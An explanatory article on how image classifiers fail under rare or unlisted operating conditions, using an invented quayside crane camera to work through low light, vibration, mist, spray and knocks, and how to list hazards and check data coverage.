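# Robustness of image classifiers to rare and unanticipated operating conditions

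## What an image classifier learns, and what an operating condition is

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. A training procedure, rather than a developer, produces the rule for assigning labels, using example pictures that people have already labelled. Robustness is the degree to which the model keeps giving correct labels when pictures change in ways that do not affect the right answer. Many such changes come from operating conditions, which are states of the surroundings, the camera or its mounting that affect the image, such as dusk, a wet lens or a bracket knocked out of line.

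The following example and all figures for it are invented. A fixed camera on a quay points at the area where a crane sets down containers. A classifier labels each image "clear" or "occupied", and the crane may lower a load only when the label is "clear". The camera works outdoors all year, in low light, vibration, humidity and sea spray, and passing equipment occasionally bumps it.

### Training and the held-out test

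Programmers write the rules in conventional software, but a machine learning system learns its rules from data. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) argue that this is why older safety standards fit these systems badly, since a specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

For the quayside camera, staff would first collect several thousand images and label each one "clear" or "occupied". The model is a long formula with a very large number of adjustable values, which start out more or less at random. It takes in an image's pixels and produces a score for each label. For each image, the training program computes a penalty that grows as the score for the correct label falls, then adjusts the values slightly to lower the penalty. It goes through the whole collection many times.

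*Density-Softmax* (2023) describes a common structure for an image classifier. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, another step turns that list into one raw value per label, and the softmax function converts the raw values into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw values are 2 for "clear" and 0 for "occupied", the probability of "clear" is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 0.88, and the probability of "occupied" is about 0.12.

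The scores add up to 1 for any input. Even a black frame gets scores for "clear" and "occupied", because the model has no third class unless someone adds one. A score of 0.88 also does not automatically mean an 88% chance of being right. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls such numbers well calibrated only if statements with probability p turn out true with frequency p where the model is used.

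When training ends, the developers freeze the model's adjustable values. They then run the model on a test set of images they held out of training, which usually come from the same collection as the training images. The error rate is the fraction of test images that the model labels wrongly, and accuracy is the fraction it labels correctly. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives the conditions under which the measured error rate is a good estimate of the true one. The test set must be large enough, the classifier must not depend on it, and its images must come from the same distribution (roughly, the same overall mix) as the images that matter. The last condition is hard to check because people usually lack a precise definition of that distribution.

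Independence from the test set is also easier to lose than it seems. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a developer who gets a test result, has a better idea overnight and wants to test the new model on the same images. The old result has influenced the new model, so the images are no longer a test set in the strict sense.

### A false "clear" and a false "occupied"

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but on the quay a false "clear" is much more dangerous than a false "occupied". In a false "clear", the model outputs "clear" while somebody is in the working area, and the crane may lower a container onto that person. A false "occupied" stops the crane above an empty area. This delays work, and a crew that gets too many false stops may start to override the camera, which is also a safety problem.

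Suppose somebody is in the area in 2 of every 100 images. A model that outputs "clear" for every image is 98% accurate but misses every person. Developers therefore need to count missed people and false alarms separately.

Changing the score at which the crane stops trades one kind of error for the other. If the crane stops whenever the score for "occupied" exceeds 0.1 instead of 0.5, it will stop for the image above, which scored 0.12. The lower threshold produces fewer false "clear" labels but more unnecessary stops. The National Academies apply the same reasoning to training. They say that error rates should be much lower in situations that threaten more severe harm, and that developers can work towards this with cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some mistakes more heavily than others.

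### From the quay to the label

The numbers a classifier receives are the result of a long chain of steps. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues) models this chain as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches an observer, which consists of optics, a sensor and initial processing. An algorithm then extracts an answer. Each transition can distort or remove information, and *CV-HAZOP* assigns every hazard to the place where it first arises, even if the damage only becomes visible in the output.

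On the quay, light from the sun or a floodlight reflects off concrete, containers and people, and some of it passes through the air, the window of the camera housing and the lens. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) describes what happens inside the camera. A mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the sensor, and millions of receivers turn the light into electrical charge and then into numbers. An image processor fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, and sharpens and compresses the image before it reaches the classifier.

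Exposure affects several of these steps at once. Exposure time is how long the sensor collects light, the lens opening controls how much light gets in, and gain (the "ISO" setting on a camera) amplifies the signal. With auto exposure, the camera sets these values itself.

| Operating condition | Where it enters the chain | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Low light | At the light source, outside the camera | Auto exposure compensates with a longer exposure, a wider opening or more gain |
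| Vibration | At the mounting and the lens, during the exposure | The picture moves across the sensor while the sensor collects light |
| Humidity | In the air as mist, on the glass as condensation, sometimes inside the camera body | Haze and halos; inside the body, possibly no image at all |
| Spray | On the outer glass, as drops and later as dried salt | Spots hide part of the view; salt water corrodes lens and body |
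| Bumps | At the mounting, sometimes at the lens | The framing shifts; a hard knock can crack the glass |

Several of these entries follow Ceccarelli and Secci, who went through a vehicle camera part by part and listed how each could fail. They lacked the data to rate the risk of each failure credibly, so their list shows what can happen but not how often. A camera on a quay will also wear differently from one on a vehicle.

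Operating conditions can affect one another. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) uses low light as an example. Correcting for low light often causes another problem. A longer exposure can cause motion blur, a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and a higher gain adds noise. All three problems can appear in one picture. A crane that shakes the camera equally by day and by night may therefore spoil only the night images, because only those need long exposures.

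*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much capture settings matter. The researchers photographed 20 printed pictures under five levels of light and with 27 manual exposure settings, then gave the photographs to 12 classifier configurations. In their reference set-up, accuracy averaged 31.18% over all manual settings and 79.17% when the researchers picked the best setting for each picture and classifier. The second figure is inflated because the settings were picked with hindsight, and 20 pictures is a small sample, but the printed pictures and the classifiers were the same in both cases. Yuan and colleagues also point out that digital processing after capture cannot recover information that the camera lost when it formed the image.

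### When the images change and the labels do not

Training and held-out testing rely on the assumption that images in use will resemble those in the collection. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that this rarely holds in practice. Distribution shift is the difference between the images developers used to train a model and the images it receives in use. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) gives an example from driving, with training by day in a park and use by night in a city.

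In a covariate shift, the distribution of images x changes, so P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), but the relation between an image and its label y stays the same, so P_train(y | x) = P_use(y | x). For example, spray leaves drops on the window that change the image, but the correct label is still "occupied" if someone is in the working area.

In theory this kind of shift is mild, because the ideal classifier stays the same. In practice, training finds a rule that does well on the collected images rather than the ideal classifier, and that rule may give any label to images far from them. There is also a physical limit, because an image can lose the evidence for a label that is still correct. No classifier can find a person in a frame where thick condensation has completely hidden them.

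Other changes on the quay fall outside the definition:

- If fewer people work at night, the share of "occupied" images drops. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this label shift.
- If the port changes its rule on what counts as "occupied", say by including parked trailers, the meaning of the label changes. The textbook's term is concept shift.
- If a bump turns the camera, a figure at the left edge of the image may now stand inside the working area, where the same figure in the same pixels used to stand outside it. The right answer for an identical image has changed, so a more varied set of blurred and darkened training pictures would not help.

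### Accident and attack

Corruption is researchers' term for accidental image degradation, such as that caused by spray, dusk or vibration. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the input to produce a wrong label, for instance by putting stickers on an object. Drenkow and colleagues use the term "natural robustness" for robustness to conditions that occur without an attacker.

Ceccarelli and Secci note that a single dead pixel may well leave an image usable, whereas a single deliberately modified pixel may not. The defects are about the same size, but the dead pixel's position is due to chance, while an attacker searched for the other one. For spray, engineers can ask how often drops land on the window and how much of it they cover. For an attack, they need to know the worst pattern the attacker can find, and past frequencies are a poor guide to that. Good results against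 spray therefore do not prove security, and a port that expects sabotage needs a separate analysis.

### Rare conditions and conditions that nobody listed

A wet, moonless night with the floodlight out may occur twice a year. If the port has listed this condition, it is rare but anticipated. Staff can photograph it or stage it, and decide in advance what the crane should do. Its rarity is still a problem because statistical learning tends to favour common cases, as the National Academies note, and to achieve a low overall error rate by making more mistakes on rare ones. If the rare cases become common, for example because a new timetable moves work into winter evenings, the error rate rises even though the model has not changed.

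A condition that nobody listed is a different problem. For example, a fire drill might cover the quay in white foam, or a welder on the next berth might throw blue flashes across the window. No one will have requested training images of these conditions or tested the classifier on them. They may still fall within the operational design domain, the written set of conditions in which the system should work, if it specifies only light levels and weather. The National Academies describe such settings as open worlds, where something new turns up even within the permitted conditions. They also see a paradox in collecting examples of novelty, because once a team has the images, it will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel.

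How often a condition occurs is separate from whether anyone listed it. For example, a tug might throw spray over the camera every morning, but the spray is still unanticipated if the people who wrote the list visited only in the afternoon.

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" in different ways. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reserves it for inputs that share no content with the training data and lie beyond reasonably foreseeable shifts. Others apply it to any image unlike those in the training data, which would include a wet-night image even though the port listed wet nights years ago. Safety standards have also started to cover the unforeseen case. Tambon and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, which addresses hazards that arise without a fault in the system, because the system was not built for the situation. They add that the standard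 lacks strict criteria for out-of-distribution inputs.

### Why dry days are weak evidence about a wet night

Suppose the port collected all its images on dry days and held out 10,000 of them at random as a test set. Any condition missing from the collection is also missing from the test set, so the test includes no wet nights. If the classifier labels 9,900 of the 10,000 images correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on dry days is about 98.8% to 99.2%.

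Suppose 5% of the images in use come from wet nights. The test does not constrain accuracy on these images. If it is 60%, then out of 10,000 images in use, the 9,500 from dry days produce about 95 errors and the 500 from wet nights produce 200. Overall accuracy would still be about 97%, even though the crew on a wet night would get the wrong label for two in five images.

*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned that texture.

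In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors, models that locate objects as well as name them, on 12,424 driving images from clear days and tested them without further training on fog, rain, snow and night. The standard detection score fell by up to 62.90% of its clear-weather value at night. Because the clear and adverse images came from different datasets, places and cameras changed too, so Mahin and colleagues are not justified in attributing the losses to weather and light alone. Their models are also detectors rather than classifiers, and the size of the drop does not transfer to a quay. But even a more precise clear-day score could not have been used to predict the drop. Likewise, another 10,000 dry-day images from the port would narrow the range of 98.8% to 99.2%, but the accuracy on wet nights would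 still be unknown.

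## How low light, vibration, humidity, spray and bumps change the image

A wet night differs from a dry day in the amount of light and the condition of the air and the glass in front of the lens, and some of these differences last longer than others. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) classify sensor faults by how long they last, using three terms from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Transient faults pass, intermittent faults come and go, and permanent faults stay. According to the paper, weather effects are often transient, while hardware faults are typically permanent or slowly get worse. A port can wait for mist to clear, but a loose lens will blur the images until a technician tightens it.

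The worked examples below use two more invented details about the quayside camera. It stands 40 metres from the working area, and its focal length is 1,500 pixels. A focal length in pixels is the focal length divided by the spacing of the pixels on the sensor, so a 5-millimetre lens over pixels 3.45 micrometres apart has a focal length of about 1,450 pixels. If the camera turns through an angle θ, the middle of the picture moves by 1,500 × tan θ pixels.

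### Low light

Light releases electrons in each pixel, and the camera measures how many have collected by the end of the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the number varies from one exposure to the next even under a perfectly steady lamp. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the typical variation is √N. Engineers call this shot noise, and even a perfect sensor would have it, as Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, point out. The camera's circuits add their own variation, the read noise σ. The squares of the two add up, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

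SNR = N / √(N + σ²)

The European Machine Vision Association's *Standard for Characterization of Image Sensors and Cameras* (2021) adds a small term to the same formula for rounding to whole digital values. With a read noise of 5 electrons, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has an SNR of about 100. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 electrons and has an SNR of about 9.

Suppose a worker's jacket sends the camera 10% less light than the concrete behind it. In the bright picture, the difference is 1,000 electrons, about ten times the noise. In the dark picture, the difference is 10 electrons and the noise is 11, so no single pixel shows the jacket reliably. A classifier combines many pixels, so it may still find a large dark shape. Small details, such as a hand on the edge of a container, are lost first.

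Very dark images also contain patterned noise. Wei and colleagues describe horizontal stripes from the readout circuits, and a colour cast that arises because the unwanted signal from heat differs between colour channels. Averaging neighbouring pixels does little to remove a stripe, since all the pixels in a row share the same error.

Gain does not solve the problem, because it amplifies the signal and the noise by the same factor and so cancels out of EMVA's formula, apart from the rounding term. The grain in a high-gain picture comes mostly from the shortage of light that made the gain necessary. Heat adds noise by releasing electrons in the sensor. These build up in proportion to the exposure time, and faster when the sensor is warm, so a long exposure in a hot housing helps less than the formula with a fixed σ suggests.

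The most direct remedy is more light on the working area, and the position of the lamp matters. Light from a lamp next to the camera spreads out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the total that returns falls with the fourth power of the distance, as Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024) note for headlights in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*. A person twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the light, spread over a quarter as many pixels. Lamps above the working area avoid most of this loss. They still need maintenance, and LEDs lose brightness as they heat up, according to Williamson (2017) in *Making machine vision robust*, an article from a supplier of vision systems.

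A wider lens opening or a longer exposure also collects more light, but a wider opening keeps less of the scene in focus and a longer exposure can blur the image. Wei and colleagues note that a flash can distort colours and reaches only nearby objects. Software can align and merge a burst of short exposures, but the people and vehicles that the quayside camera has to find may leave ghost images if they move.

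A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it needs no lamp. Jobert and colleagues used two thermal cameras to film pedestrians and a cyclist by day, at dusk and at night, and found no significant difference in a detector's confidence between these times of day. Several of these researchers work for a maker of thermal sensors. A port that switched to thermal cameras would also need new thermal images for training.

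Darkness itself is transient. A failed floodlight brings it back every night until someone replaces the lamp.

### Vibration

When the crane's motors shake the camera, the image moves across the sensor during the exposure. *VibES* (2025), a study of deliberately vibrated cameras, treats the camera as a mass on a spring with a damper. Under this model, the image of a static scene moves back and forth in a sine wave.

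Suppose the quayside camera swings by 0.05° to each side of its resting position, 50 times a second. The picture then moves by A = 1,500 × tan 0.05°, or about 1.3 pixels, to each side, and the full swing is about 2.6 pixels. The blur is the distance a point travels while the sensor collects light. As long as the exposure is shorter than half a cycle, the largest possible blur is

blur = 2A × sin(π × frequency × exposure time)

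An exposure of 1/1000 of a second gives at most about 0.4 pixel of blur. The amount varies between frames even when the crane shakes equally hard, because a frame taken in the middle of the swing has the full 0.4 pixel and one taken at the turning point has almost none. An exposure of 1/30 of a second is longer than the vibration cycle of 1/50 of a second, so every frame contains the full swing of 2.6 pixels.

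Turning the camera harms the image far more than sliding it. In the *VibES* model, a sideways movement shifts the image by the focal length times the movement, divided by the distance to the scene. If the camera slides by 1 millimetre, an object 40 metres away shifts by only 0.04 pixel in the image. A bracket that lets the camera slide slightly is therefore better than one that lets it tilt.

Whether a blur of 2.6 pixels matters depends on the size of what the classifier has to find. *A Shape-Aware Total Body Photography System for In-focus Surface Coverage Optimization* (2025) describes a camera that circles a patient. Its developers calculated that the camera's movement caused a blur of 2.32 pixels, but they saw no effect in pictures of a mannequin. On the quay, a person standing 40 metres away is about 64 pixels tall, and the classifier would probably still recognise them with a blur of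 2.6 pixels. If only the person's head shows above a container, the visible part is just 7 or 8 pixels wide, and the blur is about a third of that width.

Many cameras also distort the picture because they have a rolling shutter, which starts exposing each row slightly later than the one above. *Fast Motion Deblurring for Feature Detection and Matching Using Inertial Measurements* (2018) gives a row's delay after the top row as the readout time multiplied by the row's position as a fraction of the picture's height. If the readout takes 20 milliseconds, the quayside camera completes one full swing between the top row and the bottom row, and a straight post appears as a wave that bends 1.3 pixels to each side. A shorter exposure sharpens each row but does not remove the wave, because the rows still start at different times.

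A change in lighting during the exposure causes a related fault. *Towards High-Frequency Tracking and Fast Edge-Aware Optimization* (2023) shows a frame that is half bright and half dark because the lights went out partway through. A global shutter captures all rows at once, which removes these effects but not ordinary motion blur. *Rethinking Video with a Universal Event-Based Representation* (2024) notes that global shutters are usually too expensive for consumer devices.

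A damped mount reduces the movement that reaches the camera, but only above a certain frequency. Modelled as a lightly damped mass on a spring, a mount with a natural frequency of 10 Hz would pass on about 4% of a 50 Hz shake. The same mount amplifies movement close to 10 Hz, so it could worsen a slow sway that did little harm on a rigid bracket.

Vibration blurs the image only while it lasts, but it can also do permanent damage. In *Machine Vision Adapts to Harsh Environments*, Moy (2008) calls vibration the leading cause of several failures, including lost focus, lenses unscrewing from the camera, misaligned optics and loose electrical connections. Moy, an engineer at a lens maker, gives no failure rates.

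Vibration can also degrade the parts that keep the picture sharp. In optical image stabilisation, a gyroscope senses the camera's movement and the lens moves to cancel it. In some autofocus systems, magnetic sensors measure the effects of gravity and vibration so that the lens can correct for them. Apple warns in *Exposure to vibrations, like those generated by high-powered motorcycle engines* that long exposure to strong vibration in certain frequency ranges may degrade both systems in iPhones and reduce image quality. The company advises against mounting a phone on a motorcycle with a powerful engine. For mopeds and scooters, it recommends a damping mount and advises against regular use for long periods even with one. The notice gives no frequencies or amplitudes, so it can't be used to estimate how long a stabilised camera would last on a crane.

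A camera that always looks at the same area has little need for moving optics. Williamson recommends fixed-focus lenses in metal mounts with locking screws. According to Moy, a nylon-tipped screw leaves the focusing mechanism intact but holds only against minor shocks, while a pointed metal screw holds better but scars the parts it grips. The scarring is acceptable if nobody expects to refocus the lens often.

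### Humidity

The remedies for mist in the air do not help with condensation on the glass or behind it.

In mist, droplets scatter some of the light from an object out of its path, and they scatter light from elsewhere into the camera. Let β be the fraction of light lost per metre over a short path, d the distance, J the object's brightness in clear air and A the brightness of dense fog. The camera then receives

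I = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

For two surfaces at the same distance, the second term is identical and cancels when one subtracts them. The difference between them, and with it the contrast C measured against the fog's brightness, shrinks according to

C = C₀ × e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air. Textbooks call this Koschmieder's law. Suppose the visibility is 100 metres, in the sense that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance. Then β is about 0.03 per metre, and 30% of the contrast remains at 40 metres. The jacket that differed from the concrete by 1,000 electrons now differs by 300. Scattered light has replaced what the droplets removed, so each pixel still collects around 10,000 electrons and the noise is still about 100. The difference has fallen from ten times the noise to three times. Software can stretch the contrast back to its old range, but it stretches the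 noise too.

The formula assumes evenly lit air, but the air over a quay at night is lit unevenly. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of camera systems at railway crossings, describes halos around street lamps and headlights in fog. Adding a lamp next to the camera to counter darkness can make a misty picture worse, because the lamp lights up the mist directly in front of the lens.

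No equipment on the camera can remove mist from the air, but a shorter distance helps. At 20 metres, the same mist would leave 55% of the contrast. Thermal cameras work well in smoke and dust, but Jobert and colleagues found that deep winter fog weakens the thermal image too, because the droplets absorb heat radiation. They propose combining thermal and colour images, because the two lose contrast for different physical reasons.

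Condensation forms when the glass is colder than the dew point of the surrounding air. On the outside, this often happens after a sharp drop in temperature, as Ceccarelli and Secci note, and the condensation disappears when the glass warms up. A heated window keeps the surface above the dew point, and Ceccarelli and Secci say lens heaters prevent or at least reduce condensation. However, heat that reaches the sensor increases its noise, and Moy advises keeping the sensor below 50 °C.

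Moisture inside the housing is harder to deal with because nobody can wipe it off. Moy warns that any moisture between the lens elements can fog the whole view. Seals keep water out. Adhesive seals fit into tight spaces, but their quality varies with the person who applies them, and they are unsuitable for joints that technicians have to open. Rubber gaskets are more consistent but take up room. A seal also traps the air that was in the housing when it was closed. Air at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity has a dew point of about 17 °C, so a housing closed in such air can fog from the inside on the first cool night. The fog will clear by noon and return the next night, so a technician who visits at midday will not see it.

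According to Moy, the housing window is an extra optical surface that can itself deform the image and add reflections and stray light.

### Spray

A drop of water on the window acts as a small extra lens. *Waterdrop Stereo* (2016) compares it to a fisheye lens that warps the scene behind it. Laboratory measurements in *Study of magnification and angular resolution of a single water droplet* (2025) showed that larger drops magnify unevenly and that even rays near the centre do not meet at one point. The camera focuses on the distant working area, so the drop itself is far out of focus and appears as a patch with no clear edge.

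A drop on the window can affect a patch of the image much larger than the drop itself, because light from each point in the scene passes through the window in a bundle about as wide as the lens opening, and the drop disturbs every bundle it touches. Suppose the drop is 3 millimetres wide, the lens opening is 2.3 millimetres wide, the window is 20 millimetres in front of the opening, and the focal length is 1,500 pixels. The affected patch is then about 1,500 × (3 + 2.3) / 20, or roughly 400 pixels, across. The drop covers the whole bundle only in the middle 50 pixels or so. In the rest of the patch, a blurred image lies over a weakened sharp one.

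Jobert and colleagues measured how drops on a windscreen affect a pedestrian detector. They laid the windscreen flat so that drops would stay in place, used a mirror to direct the view of a colour camera and a thermal camera at a person, and put single drops of increasing size in front of the person's image. Without a drop, the detector scored above 95% with both cameras. With drops larger than about 3 millimetres, its score with the colour camera fell below 80%, the researchers' threshold for counting a person as detected. Its score with the thermal camera did not change.

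They attribute the difference to water bending visible light but blocking heat radiation, so a drop only dims the thermal image. The cameras' openings also differed in width. Based on the focal lengths and aperture numbers in the article, the colour camera's was about 2.3 millimetres and the thermal camera's about 13.6. A 3-millimetre drop can cover all of the first opening but only about a twentieth of the second. Part of the thermal camera's advantage may therefore come from its wider opening, and a colour camera with a wider opening might have done better against single drops.

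Seawater is about 3.5% salt by weight, so each drop that dries on the window leaves a crust that scatters light, whereas fresh water leaves little behind. The crust builds up until it is washed off. At night, a salty window in front of a floodlight can produce glare over much of the picture.

Equipment to clear the window has to remove both wet drops and dried salt. A wiper removes drops, but it crosses the view with each stroke and may smear dry salt or scratch the glass. An air jet pushes away fresh drops without touching the glass, but it doesn't dissolve a salt crust, and it needs a supply of clean, dry air. If there is salt on the window, it needs a fresh-water wash before the wiper or jet starts. Moy writes that little can be done to stop material from sticking to the outer surface, and recommends regular cleaning. Some sealed lenses withstand pressure washing, so staff can clean them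 along with the rest of the machinery.

Williamson suggests compensating for dirt with more gain, software processing or brighter lamps. Only brighter lamps bring in more light, and none restores the part of the scene hidden behind a drop.

Salt also corrodes the housing over months. Ceccarelli and Secci describe corrosion that exposes the circuits, after which the image may fail in almost any way. Seawater-resistant coatings slow the corrosion, but a corroded seal needs to be replaced.

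### Bumps

If a forklift knocks the bracket and turns the camera by 1°, the picture moves by 1,500 × tan 1°, or about 26 pixels. The picture stays just as sharp, and someone glancing at it may notice nothing. In the working area 40 metres away, a 1° turn to the side shifts the view by about 0.7 metre. A 1° tilt up or down shifts the centre of the view much further along the ground, by 2.6 to 3 metres depending on the direction, because the camera is only 10 metres above the quay and sees the ground at a shallow angle. Both movements shift the picture by about the same number of pixels, so the port cannot tell from a pixel limit alone how far the boundary of the working area has moved.

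If the camera rolls about its line of sight, the centre of the picture stays still and the edges move. A roll of 1° shifts a point 900 pixels from the centre by about 16 pixels.

A knock can also push the lens out of focus, even if the lens moves only slightly. When the distance between lens and sensor changes, each point of light spreads into a disc whose width is that change divided by the lens's f-number. At f/2.2, a shift of 20 micrometres gives a disc about 9 micrometres wide, or 2.6 pixels on a sensor with 3.45-micrometre pixels. This is about as much blur as the crane's vibration causes in a 1/30-second exposure, but the blur from a shifted lens appears in every image, including those taken in daylight.

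A camera knocked out of aim or focus does not correct itself. Cameras can also move without a knock. Possenti and colleagues mention that vibration and heat make a sensor's alignment drift, and *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the cameras at its indoor robot test site drifted over a long time.

A guard rail keeps vehicles away from the bracket, and locating pins let a technician put the camera back at the same angle after a repair. Locking screws and thread adhesive secure the lens but not the bracket. A stiff bracket resists small knocks better than a soft one but passes on more of the crane's vibration. One compromise is a soft mount inside a stiff frame that limits how far the mount can move. A camera can detect a shift by comparing fixed landmarks with a stored picture, but someone still has to correct it.

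### When conditions occur together

The numbers above are for one condition at a time. At dusk, low light and vibration occur together, and the port has to choose which fault to accept. Suppose the camera collects 10,000 electrons per pixel in a 1/1000-second exposure by day. The light then falls to a hundredth of its daytime level, while the crane shakes the camera as before.

| Response at dusk | Electrons per pixel | SNR | Largest vibration blur | Other effects |
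|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1/1000 s | 100 | 9 | 0.4 pixel | Dark picture |
| Keep 1/1000 s, raise the gain | 100 | 9 | 0.4 pixel | Brighter picture with the same relative noise |
| Keep 1/1000 s, open the lens to admit four times the light | 400 | 19 | 0.4 pixel | Less of the scene in focus |
| Expose for 1/30 s | 3,300 | 58 | 2.6 pixels | Moving people blur as well |
| Keep 1/1000 s, add lamps for twenty times the light | 2,000 | 44 | 0.4 pixel | Possible glare in mist or on wet glass |

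Auto exposure often selects 1/30 of a second because it adjusts for brightness and doesn't measure how much the bracket shakes. The port can cap the exposure time, but the lamps must then make up for the lost light.

Vibration blur stops growing once the exposure covers a full swing. In this example, the largest blur reaches 2.6 pixels at 1/100 of a second, when the camera collects only 1,000 electrons per pixel. Lengthening the exposure to 1/30 of a second more than triples the light without increasing that maximum. Blur from a person's movement, however, keeps growing with the exposure. Someone who walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second covers about 56 pixels a second, which adds 1.9 pixels of blur at 1/30 of a second.

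The effects of mist and darkness multiply. By day, the difference between the jacket and the concrete was ten times the noise in clear air and three times the noise in mist. At a hundredth of the light, it was 0.9 times the noise in clear air. If the same mist forms at dusk and the scattered light dims in proportion, the difference is 3 electrons and the noise is 11, a ratio of about 0.3. A port that had checked only mist by day and clear air at dusk would have no images this poor.

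Opening the lens wider at night lets in more light, but it also enlarges the blur from a lens that has shifted. At f/1.4, a 20-micrometre shift spreads each point over about 4 pixels, instead of 2.6 at the narrower opening.

Possenti and colleagues put faults that arise from several interacting causes in a separate category, which they call synergistic. To their knowledge, nobody had catalogued these faults systematically before, so a port cannot look up which combinations matter on a quay. The causes can also occur months apart. A knock in July may loosen a seal without visibly affecting the image, and the window then fogs from the inside on the first cold night in October, after the crew has forgotten the knock.

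## Listing the conditions and checking that the data cover them

The port has to compile its own list of conditions and check its images against it. The work has five steps:

1. Write the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the camera should work.
2. Search for hazards within those conditions and at their edges.
3. Turn each hazard into a factor that staff can measure.
4. Tag every image with its value for each factor.
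5. Count the values and combinations that no image contains.

### Writing the operational design domain

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated road vehicles, groups the contents of an operational design domain (ODD) under three headings. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles and light, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle itself. The standard divides these headings into attributes narrow enough for the person writing the ODD to set limits on, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour.

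For the quayside camera, the scenery would be one berth with a concrete surface, painted boundary lines and floodlights. The dynamic elements would be people on foot, forklifts, trailers and the crane's load. For environmental conditions, the port might require at least 5 lux on the ground and visibility of at least 100 metres. A taxonomy for road vehicles has no obvious place for a shaking bracket, so the port would add a heading for the camera and its mounting. There it might allow the camera to swing up to 0.06° to each side and to point within 0.5° of its installed direction (all limits in this example are invented).

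Each limit should be specific enough that two people with the right instruments can agree on whether it is met, such as "works down to 5 lux" rather than "works in poor light". The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable as a common difficulty in testing autonomous systems.

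Excluding a condition from the operational design domain doesn't stop it from occurring. If the port excludes light below 5 lux, it doesn't need training images from darker nights, but it still needs a light meter and a rule for what the crane does when the reading falls below that limit.

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a fault, adds a way to keep track of what the team knows. It divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

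- **Known and not hazardous:** a dry day with a clean window.
- **Known and hazardous:** a night with strong vibration, if tests show that the classifier misses people.
- **Unknown and hazardous:** blue flashes from a welder that hide a person, at a port where nobody has thought of welding.
- **Unknown and not hazardous:** a new paint colour on the containers that makes no difference to the labels.

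The team aims to shrink the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Hazard searches and trials move scenarios from unknown to known. Better lamps, more training images or a narrower operational design domain can then make a known scenario less dangerous. The team can count the scenarios in the two known areas but cannot directly measure the size of the unknown ones.

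### Searching for hazards with guide words

The chemical industry was among the first to use Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a method for finding hazards. Analysts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part and combine every parameter with a set of guide words such as "less" or "other than". They ask what each combination could mean in practice. Zendel and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*, using their model of light's path from source to algorithm.

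The following invented entries show how this could work on the quay.

| Part and parameter | Guide word | Possible meaning | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | Less | A floodlight fails, or salt dims its cover | A dark jacket no longer stands out from the concrete |
| Light source, number | As well as | A trailer's headlights shine at the camera | Glare on wet glass hides part of the area |
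| Light source, timing | Temporal periodic | A failing lamp flickers | Some frames come out dark |
| Object, visible part | Part of | Only a head shows above a container | The classifier has few pixels to work with |
| Camera, exposure | More | Auto exposure selects 1/30 of a second at dusk | Vibration blurs the image |
| Camera, aim | Other than | A forklift knocks the bracket | The classifier judges the wrong patch of ground |

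One combination can have several meanings, so the analysts shouldn't stop at the first. "Less light" could also mean that a new stack of containers casts a shadow over the working area. "Other than intended aim" could mean that a technician refitted the camera badly after cleaning it, or that the port repainted the boundary lines and the camera still points at the old area. *CV-HAZOP* has a separate guide word, "where else", for deviations in position or direction like these.

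Zendel and colleagues combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. At least three of them worked on each part of the system, and they compared their results afterwards. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several. The final list had 947 entries. The process took a year, including meetings. A port could start from the public list and remove the entries that don't apply, which should take much less time. Crane drivers, cleaners and night staff should take part.

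The team also tried the checklist on three datasets for stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates depth from two images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant. They found 34 of these hazards in the first dataset, 57 in the second and 76 in the third, or 12% to 26% of the relevant entries. Many effects of the air, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three datasets. Researchers had commonly used these datasets to rank algorithms, and the rankings did not measure how well the algorithms handled the missing hazards.

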